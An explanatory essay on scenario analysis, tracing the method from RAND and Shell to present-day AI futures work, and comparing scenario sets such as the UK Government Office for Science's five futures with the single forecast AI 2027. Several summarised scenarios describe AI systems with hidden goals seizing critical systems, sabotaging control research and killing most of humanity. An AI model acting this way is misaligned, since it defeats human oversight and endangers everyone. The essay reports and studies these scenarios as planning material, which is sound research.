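# Scenario analysis of advanced AI: methods, institutions and academic reception

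## What is a scenario, and where did the method come from?

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners describe several ways events might unfold, work out what would cause each one, and ask how a plan would fare in each. American military analysts and French government planners developed the modern forms in the 1950s, and large companies took them up from the late 1960s. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use the method to think about systems that do not yet exist. Much of their vocabulary and some of their unsettled arguments come from this older tradition.

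### Scenarios, forecasts and thought experiments

A scenario describes a possible future and the events and causes that lead to it. The statement "By 2040 machines do most office work" describes only an end point, and becomes a scenario once someone explains how employers, regulators and workers got there from the present.

Scholars of futures studies, the academic field that studies possible, probable and preferable futures, have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) concluded in *Defining scenario* that this supposed confusion is largely a myth. They searched a library of texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted the words in the 77 that gave a usable definition. "Future" appeared in 53 of them, and most of the other common words concerned outside events, possibility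 and consistency, storytelling, or membership in a set of differing alternatives. Although word counts are a rough measure of agreement (two authors can both write "plausible" and mean different things) and most of the texts came from a single tradition of scenario work, the definitions have enough in common to provide a usable one.

A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen. "There is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040" is a forecast, and somebody can check it in 2040. In everyday speech, a prediction is the same kind of claim without the probability. The writer of a scenario need not claim that the story will happen or say how likely it is, and may think it unlikely.

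Scenario writers also have to explain how events come about, which thought experiments do not require. A philosopher who imagines a runaway tram bearing down on five people does not have to explain why the brakes failed, because the case exists only to test a moral principle. The two methods are not always distinct, though. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early text from the Hudson Institute, the think tank of the American strategist Herman Kahn, recommends scenarios as artificial "case histories" where real examples are scarce, which comes close to a thought experiment. But it also requires a plausible scenario to start from some reasonable version of the present and to have people behave as analysts would expect.

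### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target. A reader who mistakes one type for another will judge the scenario unfairly. Each type has two subtypes, listed on FoAM's wiki page *scenario methods*. Predictive scenarios are forecasts or what-if cases, exploratory scenarios are external or strategic, and normative scenarios are preserving or transforming. In an external scenario the driving forces lie beyond the planner's control, while a strategic scenario includes the planner's own choices.

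The effect of AI on jobs can illustrate all three types. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes a common kind of survey that asks when AI will match humans at some share of tasks, usually between 80 and 100%. An analyst could build a predictive scenario by taking the typical answer and tracing the path of the labour market up to that date. Adding a severe shortage of computer chips would make it a predictive scenario of the what-if kind.

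An exploratory example comes from Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells employee benefits. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a one-day workshop the firm ran in February 2025. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that AI displaces workers on a large scale, and mapped a sequence of events that could lead to a given outcome by 2040. The uncertainties that emerged as decisive for the insurer were whether AI would mainly destroy or create jobs and how far government would intervene in the labour market. The firm produced four scenarios, one of which set out what its executives already assumed. One of the article's authors works for Unum, so the article's claim that the exercise was valuable is not independent.

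A labour ministry might use a normative scenario to plan for median wages in 2040 that are no lower than today's, even with AI doing most clerical work. Its planners would start from that outcome and work backwards to the tax rules and training schemes that would have to exist by 2035, and then by 2030. The energy researcher John Robinson called this kind of reasoning "backcasting".

The predictive type fits less well than the other two. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Kahn and his co-author Wiener would have refused to call such work a scenario, but they include it because many practitioners use the word that way. The word is similarly ambiguous in AI research. Some researchers publish scenario sets, which are several scenarios built together to cover different outcomes of the same uncertainties. Others publish what we can call a scenario forecast, a single detailed and dated story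 that they offer as close to what they expect. Readers can fairly judge a scenario forecast by whether it came true, but not one member of a scenario set, because its authors knew that most of the set would not happen.

### From RAND to Shell

After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which weapons to fund long before it could know whether they would work, what the political situation would be, or what other countries would have built by then. In *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis at Strathclyde Business School, Bradfield (2012) writes that officials therefore needed a way to get a reliable consensus from a large and varied group of experts, and a way to simulate future conditions so that they could test policies. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research group that grew out of a 1946 project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company,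 met the first need with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Their work on the second need led to systems analysis, from which scenarios developed.

Kahn was RAND's leading authority on civil defence. He thought that military planning relied on wishful thinking, and he wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war to show it. The term "scenario" came from the cinema. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland cite, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed the word, which Hollywood had dropped, because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting. Most of this work stayed secret until he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960.

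*On Escalation*, which followed in 1965, shows what Kahn hoped to get from the method. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes its central device, a ladder of hostile acts in seven stages with a threshold between each stage and the next. Kahn argued that a government could have rational grounds for climbing the ladder. If so, it could also have rational grounds for climbing back down, a useful point when many Americans saw Soviet intentions as simply malevolent. The argument assumes that both sides reason well, and Kahn admitted that a government that had not thought the matter through might attack cities straight away. The same difficulty arises whenever a scenario depends on the motives of people its author does not know.

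In 1961 Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, where he shifted from studying war to studying society more broadly. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Wiener and published in 1967, brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature. French planners had meanwhile developed similar methods separately, and normative scenarios draw more on their work than on RAND's. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre in 1957 to work on the long-term future of France, and his approach, *La Prospective*, treated the future as something to build. His successors used it in the national economic plan.

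Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. From a study begun in 1967, the company concluded that the oil industry could not keep growing at its historical rate even until 1985. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French subsidiary who knew Kahn's work, tried writing scenarios about this. By his own account, the first attempt added nothing to what people already knew. His team then looked harder at the oil producers, combining figures on reserves and demand with role-play in which staff acted as the main players. They found that no country had both ample reserves and enough use for the revenue to want to pump its oil quickly. Unless the importing countries sharply cut their consumption, a squeeze on supply was close to certain. Senior managers saw the scenarios in 1972, and the price shock came in 1973.

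Hughes stresses how certain Wack's conclusion was, though people often tell this story as a triumph of keeping an open mind about the future. Wack separated what events already under way had settled from what remained open, and his important finding was in the settled part. He could do this because he was studying one market over a few years, with players whose motives he could treat as known and fixed. The method's most celebrated success therefore came in a case where careful analysis could get close to a forecast. It is weaker evidence for what scenarios can do over longer periods, when the technology is uncertain and nobody is sure who the main players will be. The larger claim, that scenarios lifted Shell from a minor place among the big oil companies to second, rests on reputation. Bradfield found few empirical studies that test the method's benefits.

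General Electric was experimenting with scenarios at about the same time, and in 1971 it produced four for 1980. Millett (2009) argues in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that both companies changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn had meant a sequence of events from the present into the future, whereas the corporate planners meant alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Hughes reads the Shell work differently and credits its storylines with giving managers signposts that showed which path events were taking. Both meanings are still in use. A description of 2040 that leaves out the path leading to it gives a planner nothing to watch for in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep causes in the definition.

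The practice spread from Shell to consultancies such as Global Business Network and to business schools. Bradfield came across it as an MBA student at Strathclyde, after years of producing company forecasts that kept missing some large, unforeseen event. As the practice spread, its methods multiplied. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, group them into three schools, which Bradfield's thesis describes in detail. Planners in the "intuitive logics" school, which grew out of Shell's work, build stories through discussion and causal reasoning. Those in the second school extend past trends, then adjust them for the estimated probability and impact of surprising events. The third school, which is French, later combined elements of the other two. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning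 for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, observe that much of the peer-reviewed literature on scenarios still appears outside the mainstream management journals.

### Plausible, not probable

Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have records of many houses, and engineers can estimate when a bridge will fail by testing its materials. A planner facing a change that has no close precedent and works through mechanisms nobody understands well has neither kind of evidence, so a probability such as 15% may reflect little more than a hunch. Planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities anyway, as General Electric's planners did but Shell's did not.

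Scenario planners at Oxford's Saïd Business School agree with Shell. Ramirez and colleagues write that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and that planners cannot judge probabilities in the situations where they use scenarios. In practice, the audience judges a scenario by whether each step could follow from the one before, given what they know, rather than by how likely the whole story is.

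The second question would be a poor test for a detailed story because it would favor the vaguest scenario. Each added detail gives the planner more to work with but also makes the story less probable. For example, if a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Plausibility is enough for the Oxford group's purpose, which is to challenge the "ghost scenario", their term for the picture of the future that an organisation's current strategy is based on. Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery and bread, had treated climate change mainly as a question of cutting emissions. A scenario in which efforts against climate change fell short and harvests suffered made managers look at their suppliers. They could see the gap in the strategy without knowing how probable the scenario was. The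 Oxford position is less convincing when it comes to deciding how much to spend on closing the gap, because managers would want at least a rough probability first.

The Hudson Institute text calls plausibility "a great virtue" in a scenario but warns against relying on it, because history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. A panel that rejects every story it finds strange will miss the futures it most needs to prepare for.

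### Which future are AI authors describing?

Three terms recur in AI scenarios. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term can apply to any kind of system, so a narrow system that revolutionised energy production could qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the required level of ability varies. Researchers at Google DeepMind use a scale on which "competent" AGI outperforms at least half of skilled adults, "expert" AGI at least 90% and "virtuoso" AGI at least 99%. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and authors disagree about whether it would last weeks or decades.

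Even with these terms defined, a date for "the arrival of transformative AI" can refer to three different moments: when a laboratory first has a system that can do the work (capability), when firms and governments start using it (deployment), or when that use has changed how society runs (transformation).

Convergence Analysis sets out two definitions of transformative AI that can make researchers who expect the same events appear to disagree about when it will arrive. The research group Epoch defines it as AI that, "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". Convergence's own definition is AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Suppose two researchers both expect a laboratory to complete a sufficiently capable system in 2030, firms to adopt it widely by 2034, and the economy to have changed beyond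 recognition by 2040. The researcher who uses Epoch's definition will say that transformative AI arrives in 2030, because that definition depends only on what the system would do if people used it widely. The one who reads Convergence's definition strictly will say 2040. Convergence itself mixes the two senses when it warns that the date on which developers create transformative AI is not the date on which it transforms society, since on a strict reading of its own definition a system is not transformative AI until it has caused those changes.

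Authors disagree about how far apart the three moments lie. Convergence thinks the gap could be short, partly because people now adopt new technologies faster than they used to, and partly because an AI agent that pursued its own goals would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. A scenario writer who expects slow adoption could accept the same date for the capability and still describe a very different 2035.

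AI is hard to write scenarios about because it has no close precedent and because the systems can change between a scenario's first draft and its publication. A scenario may also influence the events it describes, since the laboratories, investors and governments in it can read it and act on it.

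## How do researchers build a set of alternative AI scenarios?

Researchers who accept that nobody can say which AI future is coming must still choose a few to describe. Half a dozen open questions, each with two or three possible answers, combine into hundreds of futures, and few readers will study more than about five. Methods differ mainly in how researchers narrow these futures down and how much they rely on participants' judgement to do so.

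### Two axes and four stories

The simplest method uses two uncertainties. Planners start from a decision and list the drivers that could affect it, such as technical progress, regulation or public trust. They rank each driver by how important and how uncertain it is. Important drivers that are predictable go into every scenario as background, while those that rank high on both counts are the critical uncertainties. The planners choose two of these, draw each as an axis between opposite outcomes, and cross the axes to make four quadrants, each the premise of a scenario. Finally, they list early events that would suggest which scenario is unfolding.

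*The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (ARL/CNI, 2024) applied this kind of two-axis grid to research libraries. More than 300 members of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI) took part through focus groups, workshops and interviews. The two organisations asked how to realise the full potential of AI in research and learning. They settled on two critical uncertainties: whether society designs AI with foresight, and how extensively society adapts to it.

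In Democratizing AI, the first of the four stories, careful design and open access to knowledge let people and machines work closely together. In Technocratic AI, research changes little because large technology companies concentrate on profitable consumer products. In Divisive AI, a hasty rollout of biased and faulty systems enriches a few people and excludes many. In Autonomous AI, machines become independent research partners and people give them more and more control, sometimes without noticing. All four stories follow the same fictional character, the director of a research-funding foundation.

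Each scenario comes with present-day trends that point towards it. For Democratizing AI, these include the rapid adoption of AI tools in education and research, and the question of whether the US Congress would fund a full-scale public computing resource for AI researchers, which then existed only as a prototype. A decision to fund it would be a good early sign because anyone can check it and it favours this scenario over the one in which technology giants lead. Rapid adoption is a poor sign because the Divisive AI scenario also starts with it.

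Two axes are easy to remember and to discuss in a workshop, but they combine some factors and leave out others. The second axis in this set combines how widely people adopt AI with how well they cope with the change. In Divisive AI, adoption is wide but people cope poorly. Neither axis covers how good the technology becomes, although this differs sharply between the scenarios. A librarian who compares Democratizing AI with Technocratic AI therefore cannot tell whether the better outcome comes from society's choices or from better technology. ARL/CNI also list 17 topics that the scenarios cover, including policy, the workforce and the environmental impact of AI. These topics cannot vary separately across only four scenarios.

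### Five scenarios on a grid of four

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also presents its scenarios on two axes. The first is the speed of progress. Either AI automates its own research and improves rapidly, or progress levels off into useful but narrow systems. The second is whether one developer dominates or several compete. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

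Plateau illustrates a fork, a single event that separates two endings and gives policymakers something definite to watch for. By 2027, models have run short of good training data, investors are losing interest, and the leading company stakes its future on one last, enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints and AI stocks collapse, but cheap, modest systems spread through daily life. In the second, the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Within months, a research group removes the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

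The Centre for Future Generations uses the grid only to present its five scenarios, which is why they do not fit neatly into the four corners. According to its account of the method, the team began with 25 parameters, or factors that could shape the course of AI, and kept nine. Each had to matter to major decisions and be as independent as possible of the others. The team left out job losses, for example, on the grounds that they mostly follow from what AI systems can do on their own. It left out a public backlash because that would mainly work through other parameters, such as the chance of an international agreement.

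The team turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions with stated thresholds. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding restrictions on the most advanced models. Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers, far too many for a grid, so the team used morphological analysis to reduce the number.

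### How morphological analysis works

Morphological analysis lists the possible states of every factor and then removes the combinations that contradict themselves. Suppose a planner chooses five factors with three states each:

| Factor | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | stalls | continues | accelerates |
| Office jobs | few disappear | many disappear | nearly all disappear |
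| Leading developer | one company | several companies | a joint project of several governments |
| International agreement | none | voluntary | binding |
| Public access to the best systems | free | paid | restricted |

Choosing one state from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. The planner looks for pairs of states that could not occur together, and decides that progress cannot stall while nearly all office jobs disappear. That pair fixes two factors and leaves three free, so it occurs in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Removing those leaves 216.

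Next the planner rules out combining a joint project of several governments with the absence of any international agreement. This pair also occurs in 27 combinations, but the planner has already removed three of them because they contain the first forbidden pair. This step therefore removes 24 more, leaving 192 (243 − 27 − 27 + 3).

Checking pairs of states takes less work than checking whole futures, especially when there are many factors. Five factors with three states each produce 90 pairs and 243 combinations, so the difference is fairly small. Ten such factors produce 405 pairs and 59,049 combinations. However, checking pairs misses any contradiction that appears only when three states occur together.

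The two exclusions in the example also differ in strength, though the arithmetic doesn't reflect this. The first is a judgement about economics. Someone who believes that firms have barely begun to use the AI they already have might think existing systems could still replace office workers, and would keep the 27 futures it rules out. The second is close to a matter of logic, because several governments cannot run a joint project without some agreement between them.

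### What the Centre threw away

The Centre's team excluded any future in which the US and China race for AI supremacy but AI has not begun to automate AI research. It reasoned that governments would not give AI such priority without the explosive gains that automated research would bring. On a grid of yes-or-no answers, this one judgement removes a quarter of all futures, 128 out of 512. Yet governments can race because they expect gains, or because they fear that a rival expects them, and policymakers would surely want to plan for a race based on mistaken expectations.

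The team also left out futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale, and said this was "not because it is unlikely". Futures with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers, and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That choice is reasonable for an exercise meant to warn, but a reader who takes the scenarios as a fair sample of what could happen will conclude that open models are more dangerous than the team claimed.

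A third rule depends on a term that the team defines inconsistently. Unless there is an international agreement, the rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors, with a narrow American lead over China. The list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than one year. The rule makes sense under that definition, because an American front-runner could not be both more and less than a year ahead. But the passage justifying the rule describes a narrow lead as at least one year, which makes the two conditions compatible. When thresholds are this sharp, a wording error can wrongly exclude a whole group of scenarios.

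The published account describes four exclusion rules. The fourth removes cases where AI research stays unautomated and no one has solved how to keep very capable systems to their developers' goals. Applied strictly to all 512 combinations, the four rules leave 210. The team then discussed these and reduced them to about ten storylines by grouping similar futures and picking the ones it considered indispensable, so the systematic part of the method did less of the narrowing than the word "morphological" might suggest.

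The Centre calls its approach "blended and pragmatic" and says that it is not offering an academic framework or a method that others could replicate everywhere. It borrowed elements of the Delphi method, but its 20 experts debated in online discussions as well as commenting in writing, whereas a textbook Delphi study would keep them anonymous. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. It also kept rewriting the scenarios after using the combinations to develop them. Reviewers doubted that an arms race must end in open conflict, so the team added an ending with a long, tense stand-off. It also wrote a new ending for Take-off in response to competitive Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. These changes probably improved the scenarios, but they also make it unlikely that a second team starting from the same nine questions would arrive at the same set.

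### Fifteen million combinations and a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to let a computer do more of the narrowing. They chose 14 factors, which they call dimensions, covering the technology itself, the competition around it and the means of controlling it. Each has three or four possible conditions. Four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three give 4^4 × 3^10, or 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper speaks of 47 conditions, but this sum and its own table of results both make it 46.)

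There were too many possible futures for a committee to discuss, so the researchers used a survey. According to *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, a call for participants, respondents would rank separate elements without ever seeing a complete scenario. The researchers recruited people from universities, AI companies, risk-analysis organisations, online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. They received 42 completed surveys on the impact of each condition and 79 on its likelihood. A fast takeoff received the highest impact score, 0.88 out of 1, and a likelihood score of 0.45. The arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years scored 0.66 for likelihood.

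The paper often writes these likelihoods as percentages, but they are not probabilities. Respondents rated arrival within 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66 and after more than 40 years at 0.43. Only one of the three can happen, so probabilities would add up to no more than 1, but these scores add up to 1.51. They are better read as ratings that show which dates respondents found more likely.

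The next step was to score pairs of conditions by averaging. Human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs the researchers had 1,120, a figure that is hard to reconstruct, since 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts items with similar scores into however many groups the user asks for, and arrived at four scenarios:

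- **Balancing Act** has weak AI, inward-looking nations and no advanced systems for more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change** has several competing powers and technology giants, with advanced AI in 20 to 40 years and institutions that struggle to keep up.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks** has general ability emerging from many limited systems that communicate with one another, also in 20 to 40 years.
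- **Emergence** has a sudden leap within 20 years, in a secretive programme outside the West during an arms race. The researchers rate it the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

The weak point is the averaging. In an ordinary morphological analysis, somebody checks whether the two conditions in each pair could be true together. Averaging two separate scores skips that check, so conditions that exclude each other can still get a fairly high score. K-means then groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not one condition would lead to the other. The resulting scenarios can be strange. Accelerating Change, for example, combines fierce geopolitical competition with fairly good safety standards and governance, and makes AI with a physical body the main source of progress. Kilian and colleagues welcome such combinations because other scenarios rarely include them. They may be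 right, but the same procedure would also produce odd combinations by accident, and it includes no test for distinguishing those from the valuable ones.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, class the study by Kilian and colleagues as cross-impact analysis, a technique in which experts judge how events affect one another's likelihood. The label fits only loosely, because the respondents rated each condition separately and the researchers worked out the correlations afterwards. Convergence Analysis objects, more fundamentally, that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion, so they are only as informative about the future as the experts are, and many people turned to scenarios because they distrusted expert forecasts of AI. Kilian and colleagues themselves cite the poor record of such forecasts and say they are exploring possible futures, not predicting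 one.

### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines workshops with a smaller morphological analysis. The office, which advises British ministers and officials on science, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

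The office published that set in April 2025, by which time the technology had moved on. For the 2026 version it worked with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department, and consulted experts from government, academia and industry through workshops and peer review. It kept the original uncertainties in broad outline but made job losses a separate one, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what that use does to employment. It also rewrote every story. The new set has three capability trajectories, which describe what AI can do by 2030, and five scenarios:

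| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Open models nearly match closed ones, which spreads both the benefits and the misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear and the economy booms |
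| Transformation Economy | The same | Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Slow Burn gets 1 for capability, 3 for distribution, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for displacement and 3 for cooperation. The scores make it easy to see that Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same technology but differ in almost everything else. Having two scenarios with the same technology is an advantage over the library scenarios, where technology and society change together.

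Even a score of 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. The stories leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The office gives no probabilities. It suggests that each department use the common set and consider what each scenario would mean for its own field.

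### Testing strategies against the set

Planners must also define what makes a strategy successful in a scenario. Evaluating strategies is half of Convergence Analysis's AI Clarity programme, whose agenda it set out in April 2024. The first half explores scenarios, especially those in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years. The second compares strategies across those scenarios to find ones that reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in every plausible case. Convergence Analysis defines existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

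The programme builds scenarios from "strategic parameters", the researcher Matthijs Maas's term for features of the world that determine which approach to governing AI makes sense. Common examples are the date of transformative AI, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making advanced systems safe. A parameter may be fixed for one organisation and open to influence for another. For example, a large government can help write the international safety standards that a small charity has to accept.

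With one or two parameters, a planner can think through every case. For example, three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of technical difficulty make a grid of nine scenarios. Convergence puts the practical limit for this approach at about four to six parameters. It cites Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, in which four parameters with three values each and one with six gave 486 combinations. To handle that many, Hua and Belfield tested the law against one parameter at a time.

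That shortcut can give the wrong answer when parameters interact. Most planners would prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and would prefer easy safety problems to hard ones. But if the safety problems are easy and advanced AI would bring large benefits, the earlier date might be better.

Convergence judges strategies using threat models, which describe a catastrophe and the path to it, and theories of victory, which describe how the world avoids one. Threat models are hard to use because events that would not end humanity's prospects can still change the risk of a later disaster. AI-generated misinformation could raise that risk by weakening a society's ability to respond, while a modest accident might lower it by frightening governments into acting. Convergence therefore thinks planning towards a good outcome may be simpler than planning around a list of bad ones.

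A theory of victory has to be plausible, actionable and lasting. A strategy that holds the risk from AI at a low but constant level fails the last requirement because it only delays the problem. If AI carried a steady 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Convergence allows, however, that delay may sometimes be the best available option.

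### Who chooses the factors, and what goes missing?

Convergence says that no single set of parameters is correct. For example, the Government Office for Science gave labour displacement its own dimension, while the Centre for Future Generations removed job losses from its list because it saw them as a consequence of other factors. Each choice suits its purpose, since a British department has to plan for unemployment whatever causes it, and the Centre wanted independent causes. But readers of the British scenarios will think of AI largely as an economic event, while readers of the Centre's will think more about races, treaties and control.

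The choice of people matters in a similar way. Kilian and colleagues recruited partly at conferences on existential risk, whose attendees are likely to rate extreme dangers highly. The Centre excluded anyone with direct ties to industry from its panel to protect its independence from commercial interests, and it concedes that the panel may still underrepresent some perspectives. The panel included two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario forecast AI 2027, and the Centre used the project's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Shared advisers may partly explain any resemblance between scenario sets from different organisations.

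The committees mostly included extreme outcomes in their sets. The British set has AI systems that resist human control. One of the Centre's scenarios ends with a war over Taiwan, and another with a loss of control to machines. The library scenarios are milder, perhaps because research libraries must still have a role in them.

None of the British scenarios has AI progress stopping in 2026, because even the lowest capability score assumes substantial gains. None has very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, although the Government Office for Science admits that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could cause this. Its only take-off scenario also includes systems with hidden goals, so an official who wants to know how a rapid but well-controlled take-off would affect the labour market has no scenario to use. Adding one would be easy, but every set small enough to use will have gaps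 of this kind, and users will notice them only if the team publishes the combinations it discarded along with the scenarios.

### What kind of society will AI arrive in?

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that most AI scenarios mistakenly start from the technology rather than from society. They use the atomic bomb as an example. Physicists explained nuclear fission in early 1939, and the United States used the weapon in 1945, at the end of a world war and on the eve of a long rivalry between two blocs. If the physics had been ready around 1930, the same bomb would have arrived in a world of mass unemployment and rising dictatorships, and the following decades would have been very different. Someone who studied only the technology could not have foreseen either outcome.

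Some researchers propose building one set of scenarios for AI and another for the society or organisation that will receive it, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each social one. They give the example of an AI tool that sorts research papers by subject and finds links between distant fields. The tool could lead to new collaborations if universities reward work across disciplines, but it would have little effect, however well it worked, if they keep their departments apart and resist change.

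This criticism is justified. The Government Office for Science describes its framing as "techno-political" and says its critical uncertainties do not focus explicitly on social effects such as loneliness or inequality. The Centre left a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan out of its core parameters because they act through other factors, although both appear as events in its stories. Researchers who built a set by injection would have to consider each AI future with and without the recession.

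AI scenarios and social scenarios cannot be combined freely, because social conditions also affect which technologies are developed. By Virmajoki and Laakkonen's own account, the United States accelerated its nuclear research after a warning that Germany might be exploring atomic weapons. International tension therefore helped to create the bomb as well as determining how governments used it. Similarly, a deep recession could cut the investment that a rapid AI scenario depends on. Some pairs of AI and social scenarios are therefore contradictory, and planners would need to check for these as they check pairs of states in a morphological analysis. Four AI scenarios and four social ones make 16 pairs, few enough to check in an afternoon.

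### Can language models do the drafting?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt most of the jobs described above. Planners can ask it to suggest drivers they have overlooked, identify pairs of states that look contradictory, or write a story that fits a given row of settings. The story is the easiest part to delegate but the hardest to judge, because fluent prose can hide a missing cause. A model that has learned from published scenarios may also well repeat familiar ones, although a set of scenarios is meant to show planners something they had not considered.

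A blind comparison would give good evidence of how using a model affects the quality of scenarios. Experts would count the contradictions in each draft, and the plausible futures found in no other draft, without knowing which drafts a model had helped write. The library and Centre projects cannot provide this evidence. ARL/CNI credit their narratives to five named writers, and the Centre describes a team that drafted its stories year by year, then spent months revising them in response to outside criticism. A model could shorten the drafting, but the Centre spent much of its effort finding errors in its first drafts.

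## How is a single detailed scenario such as AI 2027 written?

The Centre for Future Generations and the British government each wrote five scenarios and gave none of them a probability. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a new non-profit, instead published a scenario forecast, a single story full of dates and figures that it hoped would prove accurate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become far more capable than any human within about a year.

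### Writing forward from the present

The AI 2027 team started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible.

An early part of *AI 2027* shows how one step leads to another. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithm research 50% faster. A rival that stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) would gain nearly as much, so they become worth stealing. OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs but probably not a determined state. Chinese spies think they could take the weights, though perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable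 to steal. Writing the story requires working out when and why China would steal a leading model, whereas a morphological analysis would record only whether it does.

China steals a model in early 2027, narrowing OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain's systems automate coding, then the rest of AI research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI designs successors that share its own goals, gains control of an economy full of robots, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, though nobody could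 be sure of that in advance.

The team finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Co-author Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they had tried to write a good ending that would hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months. They could not find a version with believable international politics, so they settled for one in which humanity gets lucky. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of the scenario, once worked at MIRI. Lifland thinks the failed drafts taught the team something, and they probably did. But the failure of a few AI researchers to imagine a workable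 treaty is weak evidence that diplomats could not negotiate one.

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, and Larsen joined in the middle of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, supplied the overall vision, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that hundreds of people reviewed drafts, including Gary Marcus, a sceptic about rapid progress. The team also drew on about 25 role-play exercises. These begin in April 2027 in the story, the last point at which the team considered its predictions anywhere near robust.

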